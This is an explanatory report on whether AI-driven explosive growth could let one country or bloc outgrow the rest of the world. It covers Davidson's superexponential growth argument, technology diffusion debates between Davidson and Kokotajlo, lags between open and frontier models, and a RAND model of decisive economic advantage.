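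At four to one, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%. That figure separates the two sides' estimates and is not a forecast by either. Someone who put the chance at 20% might still want better odds to bet on such growth, since the winnings would be worth less when everybody is suddenly much richer.

MacAskill's side would narrowly win the bet in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues measure growth on a logarithmic scale, and their 15.4% is equivalent to ordinary growth of 16.6%, or about 16% per person. That is only about half the rate that counts as explosive, so Moll could lose the bet without explosive growth.

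*A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, sided with Moll. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that by November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side and Moll's stake had doubled to $80,000. It also places Robin Hanson on Moll's side. Hanson's own model predicts explosive growth once machines can do human jobs, so his position makes sense only as a view about timing, or about how long the last jobs will take to automate.

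### What the data show so far

American output is growing at an ordinary pace of about 2% a year. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) implies this figure by describing growth in the extreme scenario as more than seven times the current rate. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the official estimate for the third quarter of 2026 has since gone up, and that macroeconomists surveyed at the end of November expected growth to continue. The economist Gad Levanon forecasts growth of 3–4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession.

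AI already contributes to growth, mainly because companies are spending so much to build it. Building a data centre raises output whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive. EconoTimes reports an estimate that spending to build AI added 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the year to September 2026.

None of the forecasts implies that productivity statistics should look unusual yet. With AI doing 1.4% of work, the Anthropic Institute's formula gives a total productivity gain of 0.25% to 0.4% since 2024, too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Almost all of the difference between its scenarios comes after 2027, so current statistics are poor evidence for either side.

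The amount of work AI does should separate the scenarios sooner. The table follows the growth curves in the model.

| Share of work AI does | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Mid-2028 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

The starting figure is a rough estimate based on records of Claude use and a Census Bureau survey of businesses, so the rate of increase will be more informative than the level. If AI's share of work triples between mid-2026 and mid-2027, the economy is on the extreme path, at least for now. A rise of about a third would put it on the modest path.

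Output figures could be misleading in the meantime. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek said the next year or two should show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, but the article notes that other economic shocks could hide the early signs. The macroeconomists in Econbrowser's report thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next recession. Such a collapse could reduce growth just as AI began to do a noticeable share of the work.

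## How one country could outgrow the rest of the world

If all countries grow at the same rate, each country's share of world output stays the same. Superexponential growth, in which an economy grows faster as it gets larger, could make the rates unequal. The largest economy would then grow fastest, and its share would keep rising.

Tom Davidson makes this argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). A country outgrows the world if growth alone gives it such a large share of world output that everyone else combined is economically minor. It might then gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson thinks a country is more likely to do this than a company, and he describes his conclusions as tentative.

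### Why the larger economy pulls away

Davidson starts with economies that neither trade nor copy one another's technology. The output of each follows the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant that sets the pace. An economy on this path grows at a rate of k × Y, so its growth rate doubles whenever its output doubles. This is Roodman's relation between growth and size, with B equal to 1.

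Suppose k is 0.0005 and two isolated economies start with outputs of 60 and 40. The growth rates in the table are continuously compounded and apply at the start.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 4.3% | 50 | 2.5% | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5% | 67 | 3.3% | 69% |
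| 25 | 240 | 12% | 80 | 4% | 75% |
| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 86% |
| 32 | 1,500 | 75% | 111 | 5.6% | 93% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 5.9% | 98% |

The larger economy's share rises by 15 percentage points in the first 25 years and by 23 points in the next eight. By year 33 its output is doubling every 12 weeks, and four months later the formula gives infinite output. No real economy could produce that, so the larger economy reaches the shares in the last few rows of the table on schedule only if growth keeps accelerating until then.

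If growth stops accelerating earlier, the larger economy's lead depends on how many years ahead it is. The smaller economy reaches an output of 60 after 16.7 years, and from then on it repeats what the larger one did 16.7 years before. The gap in years never changes, but it corresponds to more and more output as growth speeds up. If growth eventually settles at a steady rate in both economies, the larger one stays ahead by as much as an economy grows in 16.7 years at that rate.

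| Growth settles at | Larger economy's eventual share |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | 69% |
| 10% a year | 83% |
| 20% a year | 95% |
| 30% a year | 99% |

If growth settles at 30% a year, the larger economy takes about 46 years to reach 99% of world output. Davidson uses the same reasoning to estimate that output would have to double every couple of years for a leading country to end up with nearly all of the world's output. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 3.5% growth for 2050 even with very capable AI, and growth at that rate would hardly change any country's share.

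The formula makes growth respond to size more strongly than it has in the past, when B was 0.55 by Roodman's estimate. If B is 0.55 and the larger economy again starts at 3% growth, its output reaches infinity in 61 years instead of 33. The smaller economy is still about 15 years behind, so the eventual shares are nearly the same. So the argument depends much more on how fast growth eventually becomes than on the exact shape of the curve.

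### Trade among everyone else

In practice, countries trade, and a group that trades extensively can grow like one large economy. If the United States, with about a quarter of world output, cut itself off while everyone else traded freely, its share would fall to 3% after 25 years, according to the formula. Davidson therefore concludes that a leader needs to start with more than half of world output, alone or with its allies. It could then stop trading and still outgrow the rest, which would let it refuse any deal that threatened its lead.

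He doubts that the United States could use trade negotiations to raise its share of world output from a quarter to more than half. Threatening to stop trading would achieve little, because isolation would hurt the United States most. The obvious fair deal would divide the gains from trade so that every country kept its share of world output. A century of trade has not given the United States a majority of world output either.

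An alliance of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia might already have a majority of world output, since Davidson's figures for them add up to 50.5%. In the formula, the excluded countries would be less than ten months behind. If growth settled at 30% a year, the alliance would end up with only 55% of world output. To reach 90%, it would need output to double every three months. Davidson finds it plausible that technology at its limits would allow doubling times of weeks, but a bare majority would give the alliance little advantage unless growth got close to that.

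The majority also disappears when output is measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the same money buying more in poorer countries. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts the United States at 14.6% of world output in 2025 on this basis, China at 19.6%, and all 43 advanced economies together at 39.4%. Purchasing power parity is a better guide to how much countries produce, but market exchange rates are a better guide to which countries can afford imported chips and machines. Neither directly measures the ability to build robots and factories, which matters most in the argument.

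All of these calculations assume that every country gets advanced AI at the same time. Growth in a large bloc without it would not accelerate. Anton Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, argues that most countries will never build AI at the frontier, and that trying to shut out foreign AI would make their position worse. Companies without the best AI would become less competitive, so governments would have to protect more and more of the economy. Living standards could keep rising, but exports such as Japanese machines and Milanese suits would buy a shrinking share of what the rest of the world produced. If Leicht is right, the excluded countries could not rely on size alone and would also need AI nearly as good as the leader's.

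### The cost of cutting ties

A country that refuses to trade would find it harder to outgrow the world than the formula implies, because no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, are made through a long series of specialised steps in different countries. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of ASML's technical knowledge before it could replace those machines.

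Davidson replies that a sudden break in trade would therefore reduce output but would not necessarily change which country comes out ahead. If the break cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a leader with 60% of world output would still have 60%, and it would still outgrow the others once it had rebuilt the missing industries.

Breaking off trade also sets an economy back less as growth speeds up. In the example, losing two-thirds of its output in year 25 would set the larger economy back 17 years, while the same loss in year 33 would set it back only eight months. A government that wanted to dominate might therefore wait until growth was very fast, or withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly but never fell. It could also threaten to break off trade in order to negotiate a deal that avoided most of the damage and preserved its lead.

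However, a break in trade might not reduce everyone's output by the same proportion. If it cut the leader's output to a third but everyone else's only to a half, economies of 60 and 40 would both fall to 20, and the leader would no longer produce most of the world's output. The United States is particularly exposed in chips, since it designs many of the best ones but depends on other countries to make them. Rivals could also prepare by stockpiling parts or developing substitutes, especially if the leader withdrew slowly.

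A bloc of countries would have fewer gaps to fill than a single country. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report by the Council of Economic Advisers, describes Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Its members include Japan, which makes chipmaking equipment, and Qatar, which invests in data centres. The partnership is far from a plan to outgrow everyone else, and the report presents technology exports as a way to establish American dominance. Selling AI abroad could make the United States richer and more influential, but it would also help other economies grow.

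### The danger of setting a precedent

Members of a bloc that excluded everyone else might later be excluded themselves. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of world output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer an arrangement that never excluded anyone.

Davidson gives several reasons why the risk of a later split might not deter a bloc's members. Some people take the risk anyway, just as groups stage coups even though a successful coup makes the next one more likely. AI might let members commit credibly to staying together. A shared ideology, such as a belief in democracy, might unite a bloc against outsiders without giving any part of it a similar reason to break away. A single country would have less to fear, because its government could stop half of its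 economy from abandoning the other half. Davidson finds the last two reasons the most convincing.

The point about government applies to a country but not to an alliance. By Davidson's figures, the United States produces almost exactly half of its proposed bloc's output. If it also led in AI, it would soon produce a clear majority and could then outgrow its allies too. A shared belief in democracy might prevent this, but only if that belief survived changes of government in every major member.

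Allies already have some reason for concern. Leicht reports that Anthropic first released its Claude Mythos 5 model in April 2026 to a limited group that included no company or government outside the United States. When Anthropic planned to expand access, the US government intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. By late May, a few American companies had had sole use of the most capable model for two months. A two-month delay is very different from lasting exclusion, but it shows that the United States will sometimes put itself ahead of its allies.

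### Whether one country could pass one half

Without allies, the United States or China would first have to reach half of world output by some other means. Davidson looks to the Industrial Revolution for a precedent. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. At market exchange rates, American output is now about a third of everyone else's combined. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio would change from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce just over 70% of world output. The same relative growth would raise China's share from a fifth to two-thirds.

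Most of those four centuries came before industrialisation, so figures for the whole period overstate its effect. The shares below come from *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, a table of estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

| Year | Britain's share of world output |
|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% |
| 1700 | 2.9% |
| 1820 | 5.2% |
| 1870 | 9.1% |
| 1913 | 8.3% |
| 1950 | 6.5% |

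Britain's share had already more than doubled by 1700, well before steam-powered factories. It then roughly tripled by its peak in 1870, a much smaller increase than the eightfold rise over the whole period.

| Country and measure | Share now | If output rises threefold relative to the rest | If it rises eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, market exchange rates | 25% | 50% | 73% |
| United States, purchasing power parity | 14.6% | 34% | 58% |
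| China, purchasing power parity | 19.6% | 42% | 66% |

Davidson's conclusion that a country could pass one half of world output holds in every row with the eightfold rise, but in none with the threefold rise. The highest shares in Maddison's table are about a third, for India around the year 0 and for China in 1820. The United States had 27% in 1950, when much of Europe and Asia was still recovering from the Second World War.

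Manufacturing is a better comparison, because that is where the new technology was used. According to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from 1.9% in 1750 to 22.9% in 1880. By 1900 it had fallen to 18.5%, and the United States had overtaken it with 23.6%. Britain also fell behind in output per head. Only Australia's was higher in 1870, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016), but by 1913 the United States and New Zealand had passed Britain too.

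Poorer countries did not catch up in the same way. British income per head was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today (Coefficient Giving, *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI*, 2026). An early lead in a new technology can last for centuries against some countries but only a few decades against others. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country would have to stay ahead of its strongest rivals, which Britain failed to do.

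AI could let one country outgrow the rest of the world by more than Britain did in the nineteenth century. Between 1820 and 1870, British output grew by about 2% a year and world output by about 0.9%. If a country's output grew by 30% a year while output elsewhere grew by 3%, its share of world output would rise from a quarter to half in under five years. The United States, starting from its smaller share at purchasing power parity, would need about seven and a half years to reach half.

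The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause a second "Great Divergence", like the one that separated industrial countries from the rest. It estimates that the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, although the underlying data cover only 10% to 20% of that capacity. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, where the state pays for much more of the total. Countries differed far less in the quality of their AI models. The Council cites a Microsoft estimate that Israel, the furthest behind of the seven countries with a model in the world's top 200, was only 11 months behind the United States.

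If the United States grew by 30% a year for 11 months while everyone else grew by 3%, its share of world output would rise from 25% to only 29%. A short lead could matter much more during a software intelligence explosion, but the leader would still need to turn better AI into physical production before its rivals caught up.

RAND uses the term decisive economic advantage for a lead that such feedback makes permanent. Technology diffusion, the spread of technology by trade, copying, leaks or theft, works against such a lead. Davidson considers this the most serious objection, so he expects a country to outgrow the world only if it makes a determined effort to keep its technology to itself.

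### Resources that nobody owns

A country could also increase its output by taking control of resources that belong to nobody. Some of these are on Earth, such as the high seas, but the largest by far is the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches Earth. Davidson estimates that output could rise by a factor of a billion if machines in space could capture the rest and there were enough raw materials to use it. That is about 30 doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would take about 30 years to grow that much.

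New resources do not by themselves make a country dominant. If a country with 60% of world output claims 60% of the energy in space, its share does not grow. Other countries would also have good reason to claim some of that energy, because a country that let a rival take it all could expect the rival to dominate it later.

Resources in space could, however, make an existing lead permanent. Technology presumably has limits, and a leader that reaches them first stops improving while the others catch up. Suppose better technology gave a country 90% of world output, although it held only a quarter of the Earth's useful resources. Once every country had equally good technology, output would depend on resources, and the leader's share would fall towards a quarter. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system's resources before then, it could keep its 90% share of output.

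New resources could make one country dominant only if a modest lead in the race for them secured nearly all of them. Davidson considers this plausible but leaves the question open. Machines that build copies of themselves could cause this. If a country's equipment in space doubled every year and a rival started with the same initial equipment five years later, the first country would have 32 times as much as its rival at that point. If both kept doubling every year until all the resources were taken, the first would end up with 97% of them.

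This result depends on the second country arriving late and on nobody interfering. If several countries could reach space at about the same time, they would divide the resources more evenly. They might also agree on shares in advance, as long as no country was already strong enough to ignore the agreement. Davidson suggests that the leading country might persuade others to let it go ahead by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty on Earth. Such a promise would be hard to enforce once that country controlled almost all the available energy.

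### What rivals might do

Davidson deliberately leaves out military responses, so his argument shows how a country might outgrow the world if nobody used force to stop it. That is a large assumption, because a rival that expected to become a minor economy might consider force even if the leading country had done nothing aggressive.

The timing makes this more dangerous. In the example, the smaller economy has a third of the larger one's output in year 25, a sixth in year 30, and less than a thirteenth in year 32. If output is a rough guide to military strength, a rival that intends to fight has a strong reason to do so early. But over the first 20 years the larger economy's share rises by only nine percentage points, and nobody could be sure that growth would keep accelerating. A rival might therefore attack to prevent the other country from gaining a lead that it would never have gained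 anyway.

Rivals would probably try less drastic measures first. They could form their own trading bloc, steal technology, or refuse to sell the leader materials and machines that it could not easily replace, such as gallium and germanium, which are important for making chips. If these measures failed, they could blockade the leader's shipping or sabotage its data centres, chip factories and power stations. Even a delay of a year or two could help if it gave them time to catch up in AI.

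Nuclear weapons would limit what the leading country could gain. By the IMF's figures, the American economy is more than four times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot simply tell Russia what to do. Even a country with 90% of world output would lack a decisive strategic advantage as long as a much smaller rival could destroy its cities.

Nuclear deterrence would be less useful for stopping a country's growth than for preventing an invasion. A government can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation against an invader, but a threat to risk its own destruction over another country's factories or solar collectors is harder to believe. The leader could therefore keep growing while its rivals remained safe from conquest. Eventually its technology might become good enough to intercept their missiles or destroy them before launch. Rivals that expected this would have another reason to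 act while their weapons were still effective.

The leading country could reduce the risk of war by giving other countries a stake in its growth, such as shares in its companies or guaranteed claims to resources in space. But the larger the stakes it gave away, the less it would outgrow them.

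## Whether rivals could copy their way back

Japan, South Korea and China all grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century, largely because they could copy what the leaders had to discover. This catch-up growth doesn't always bring a country level with the leader. By 2022 China had reached roughly a third of American output per person, and India about a seventh, according to figures Davidson presents for Forethought.

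A larger economy may discover more than its rivals, but it will struggle to outgrow them if they can soon use the same discoveries.

### Why AGI might spread quickly

If American companies develop AGI first, they would have a huge supply of cognitive work, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries. Davidson gives the example of American AI telling German workers how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation, also in Germany. He expects most manufacturing after AGI to be outside the United States, even if America has a big lead in AI.

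Competition would make this trade hard to stop. A single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, but several companies would undercut one another, leaving more of the profit with German manufacturers. The US government could ban the sales, but American companies would then lose much of their revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

Selling a technology also helps others copy it. Engineers can take a robot apart, and an AI company's customers can train their own models on the answers its model gives, a technique called distillation. Even an announcement can reveal a lot. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model, it published a graph showing how performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

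If anyone tries to prevent diffusion, Davidson thinks it will most likely be an American-led alliance that extends today's controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He leaves open whether American companies could instead buy up foreign factories, or instruct their AI not to help customers copy.

### Whether copying could keep pace

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks invention could speed up far more than copying. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he imagined a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. Leaks and spying would still depend on people, so they would speed up only a little. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union took another four years to build its own. At ten times the speed, the leader would make forty years'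 worth of progress in those four years.

Kokotajlo argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. If the world changed 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of three years, or even four months, might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. But when Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo responds that a whole economy leaks much more than a single AI project.

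He later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A lead measured in years shrinks automatically when everyone speeds up. For example, a company with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead of rivals that gain 100 ideas a year. If the rivals start gaining 1,000 ideas a year, the same secrets put the company less than four months ahead, and it would need 3,000 to keep its three-year lead.

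A company that made all its own discoveries could keep up that pace. Kokotajlo compares such a company to a car that joins a motorway three seconds before an identical car and stays three seconds ahead as both accelerate. But if nine-tenths of the company's progress comes from public research, its rivals speed up almost as much as it does, and its lead in time shrinks. This reliance on public research weakens the argument that a company with many competitors could keep its lead, but it matters much less if one project's AI does most of the world's research.

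In a 2025 exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo added that leaks would become rarer once AI did the research, because hardly any people would know the secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but thought that sales and publications spread more technology than spies do. He also asked why copying should be slower than inventing, since a copier starts with more clues.

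Davidson and Kokotajlo were picturing different followers. Davidson assumed that German engineers would have very capable AI of their own, or rent it from American companies. Kokotajlo assumed that they would not, and that any product they managed to copy would already be obsolete. Davidson accepted that in a very fast software intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But he expected followers to have similarly good AI once software progress slowed down, so they would still have time to catch up if building up industry took many more years.

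The disagreement therefore depends largely on how fast factories and robots can multiply. A country with a six-month head start has 1.4 times as many as its rival if they double every year, and 64 times as many if they double every month. Binder's estimates mostly range from about one to three years per doubling, which supports Davidson's view. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 5% but less than 50% chance that superintelligent AI could develop microscopic machines within three months and avoid slowly expanding ordinary factories. Nobody has shown that this is possible, but if it were, followers would have almost no time to copy anything.

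### What a fixed delay costs

As with the two isolated economies, a fixed delay leaves a follower further behind when growth is faster. The table shows how many times larger a leader's economy is than that of a follower on the same path.

| Growth per year | Follower 6 months behind | 5 years behind | 10 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| 15% | 1.07 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 1.14 | 3.7 | 13.8 |
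| 100% | 1.4 | 32 | 1,024 |

A five-year delay makes the leader only 10% larger at 2% growth, but nearly four times as large at 30%.

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, uses this idea to estimate what slow adoption could cost developing countries. In his model, companies automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. Machines become cheaper everywhere at the same rate, but poorer countries automate later because their labour is cheaper, and because loans, engineers and reliable electricity are harder to get. The delay in years is

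delay = years for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

A lagging economy's cost disadvantage is its ratio of machine costs to labour costs, divided by the same ratio in the leading economies. If the disadvantage is 10 and machine costs halve every three years, the delay is about ten years.

Past technologies give some support for a delay of that length. Latham-Proença uses estimates by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who studied 25 technologies in 139 countries. The internet and personal computers reached slow-adopting countries about six years after fast-adopting ones, and mobile phones reached them about eight years after. Even after a technology arrived, non-Western countries on average used it less than half as intensively as Western ones.

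In the central scenario, growth in the leading economies rises from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years, as machines take over all the tasks that people still do. Developing countries get the same 16-point boost ten years later. By year 25, when they have the full boost, their income would have been

e^(0.16 × 10) = 4.95

times as high if they had adopted the technology without delay. The next table shows how this ratio changes if machines take over fewer tasks or the delay is different.

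| Share of people's tasks that machines take over | Final growth rate | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 12.1% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 18% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 24.5 |

The largest ratios are the least plausible, because fast progress should also shorten the delay. If machine costs halved every year instead of every three years, a country with the same tenfold disadvantage would be only 3.3 years behind, and the ratio would fall from 5 to 1.7. High profits might also encourage companies to adopt AI sooner, though a country would still need time to build more power stations and train more engineers. The model leaves out trade and foreign investment, which could narrow or widen the gap.

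Latham-Proença counts China among the leading economies, so his results apply much more to countries such as Malawi than to the rivals that could stop the United States from dominating.

### How far behind the followers are now

The lag between AI models is the best available evidence about those rivals. Many of the strongest followers are Chinese companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI (2026) took the best open-weight model and looked up when the best closed models had been at about the same level. The average lag was four months, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025. This method counts the open model as having caught up when scores are close. If it has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months.

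Other comparisons mostly find longer lags. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI testing, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public tests with those on private tests, whose questions developers cannot access. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects results for particular skills, and a separate Epoch AI comparison covers American and Chinese models since 2023.

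| Comparison | Lag behind the best models |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models, many tests combined | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight models, public tests only | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight models, private tests only | 8–10 months |
| Open-weight models, hacking and computer security | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight models, visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

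The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can tune their models to do well on public ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost completely closed. But it warns that many of the tests are becoming too easy, and a test that every strong model passes cannot show which one is ahead.

Many businesses don't need the very best model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that Chinese open-weight models were already in use across the American economy. Companies chose them because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor,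 used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committee regards this as a security risk and compares it to the spread of Huawei's network equipment. It is also a clear example of diffusion, since companies in the leading country are using a follower's technology.

Even at 30% annual growth, a country eight months behind would have an economy only about 16% smaller than the leader's. The leader would gain anything like dominance only if the lag grew or AI progress became much faster.

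### Chip controls and withheld models

American export controls limit China's access to the most advanced AI chips. Chinese companies responded by developing dozens of cheaper open models with technology that was "good enough", according to DW (2026). The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from following closely, though the lag might have been shorter without them. The controls limit computing power more than knowledge, so a company that copies a better training method still needs chips to use it and more chips to serve its customers.

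Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could widen to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The House committee found that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, blocking distillation could slow that progress considerably. Still, a nine-month gap would be well within the range of the past few years.

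Withholding the best models could do more to slow followers down, because nobody can distil a model they can't use. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, discussed Anthropic's Fable model, which was then unavailable in any market because the US government was worried about its hacking abilities. Epoch AI warns that its estimates may be too low because companies don't always release their most capable models.

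Leicht thinks the lag could grow to about a year. The leading companies have more computing power and can use their best AI to build the next generation. If they release less, followers will also find it harder to see which research directions are working.

If a company keeps a model secret inside its laboratory, though, the model brings in no revenue and does nothing to improve the world's factories. The company can avoid some of these losses by offering a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. But the more useful the service is to foreign manufacturers, the more it helps them build advanced industries of their own.

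### What middle powers could hold on to

Leicht is mainly concerned with the middle powers, countries with substantial economies that do not build the best AI. He thinks they should concentrate on things that American AI companies need and cannot easily replace. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, South Korea makes the fast memory that AI chips require, and Japan makes other chipmaking equipment. These countries could offer a steady supply in return for access to chips and models.

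How much a company like ASML could demand from the leading AI company is uncertain. Davidson suggested to Kokotajlo that such a company could wait six months and work with the second-best AI company instead, which would take away much of the leader's advantage. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy such a company, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides.

Factories could be equally valuable if they are ready for AI. Leicht describes a robot factory full of sensors, where an AI model proposes a better way to make a part, skilled workers change the production line, and the results go back to the model. He thinks such a factory may be almost as hard to build as the AI itself. An outdated factory would give its owners much less bargaining power, because American companies could build a better one at home.

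Countries without such industries could offer data centres in return for the same commercial access to new models that American customers get. Leicht thinks a country that could supply a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years might get such a deal. He prefers agreements with AI companies to agreements with the US government, which might add unrelated demands, as American negotiators did when they brought food safety standards into talks with Britain about a technology deal. An AI company that depended on foreign data centres would also have a reason to lobby Washington against cutting off the countries that host them.

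The alternative is for a coalition of middle powers to build a frontier model together. Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years and require around three million advanced chips. A six-month delay would add at least $100 billion. The members could afford it, but they would depend on the United States for the chips and, at first, for AI coding tools. A cheaper model a few months behind the frontier would not solve the problem if those months proved decisive. Leicht does not expect the project to happen.

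Leicht is more worried that countries will sell their best assets too early. A family that owns a specialised manufacturer might accept several times its current value without realising how much more it could be worth once AI can run it. He names Prometheus, a company founded by Jeff Bezos, as a possible buyer, and wants governments to screen such purchases. If they don't, German factories could be full of the world's most advanced robots while most of the profits go to American shareholders. Germany could still tax and regulate those factories if it were strong enough to resist pressure from the country that supplied their AI.

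## A model of when an early lead becomes permanent

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about whether a lead in AI would compound faster than copying eroded it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, models this question with a set of equations. Sytsma calls a lead a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback keeps widening it until nothing the follower can realistically do would restore the balance in time to matter. Because this definition depends on whether the gap is growing, a small lead can qualify and a large one may not. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would also bring the political or military power of a decisive strategic advantage.

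### Two blocs and four gaps

The model has a leader and a follower, which can be single countries or groups of them. Both have AI that can do all human work. Four gaps separate them:

- technology (x), or how productive each bloc's AI is
- deployment (z), or how widely its economy uses that AI
- hardware (h), meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that run it
- capital (k), meaning all other machines and buildings

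Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Doubling the gap squares the ratio, so when the gap grows from 2.3 to 4.6, the leader goes from 10 times the follower's level to 100 times.

The gap in income per person is

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

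If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, k and y both soon equal x + z. If they respond slowly, the income gap is at first only 70% of that size, and it grows to the full amount as the leader builds more capital.

Three equations give the yearly change in the other gaps:

change in x = φ + λ₁x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)

change in z = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × (z − h, if that is above zero)

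change in h = ψ + μy + λ₃h

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λ₁ | Effect of the technology gap on itself: negative if copying shrinks it, positive if better AI widens it | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | Effect of the deployment gap on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | Effect of the hardware gap on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
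| β | How much a bloc improves its AI by using more of it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

### When a lead grows without self-improving AI

Suppose the head start is over, the leader has all the hardware it needs, and AI does not improve itself. The technology and deployment gaps then shrink at decay rates d₁ and d₂, which are λ₁ and λ₂ without their minus signs, and the first two equations become

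change in x = βz − d₁x

change in z = ρx − d₂z

The technology gap widens if z ÷ x is above d₁ ÷ β. The deployment gap widens if z ÷ x is below ρ ÷ d₂. Both can widen together only if the first limit is lower than the second, which means

β × ρ > d₁ × d₂

The lead grows if the product of the two cross-feedbacks exceeds the product of the two decay rates. If z ÷ x starts outside the limits, one gap shrinks while the other widens until the ratio is within the limits.

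With decay rates of 0.2 and feedbacks of 0.9, the product of the feedbacks (0.81) exceeds the product of the decay rates (0.04), so the lead grows. Both gaps widen whenever z is between 0.22 and 4.5 times x. If the two gaps are equal, each grows at a rate of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 a year, so it doubles every year. A 10% income lead then becomes 23-fold after five years and more than 500-fold after six.

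If β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.1, their product is only 0.02, and the blocs converge. The technology gap widens only if z is larger than x, and the deployment gap widens only if z is less than half of x, so they cannot both widen at once. But convergence is slow. The gaps eventually halve about every 12 years, and in that time a fivefold lead would shrink to a little over twofold.

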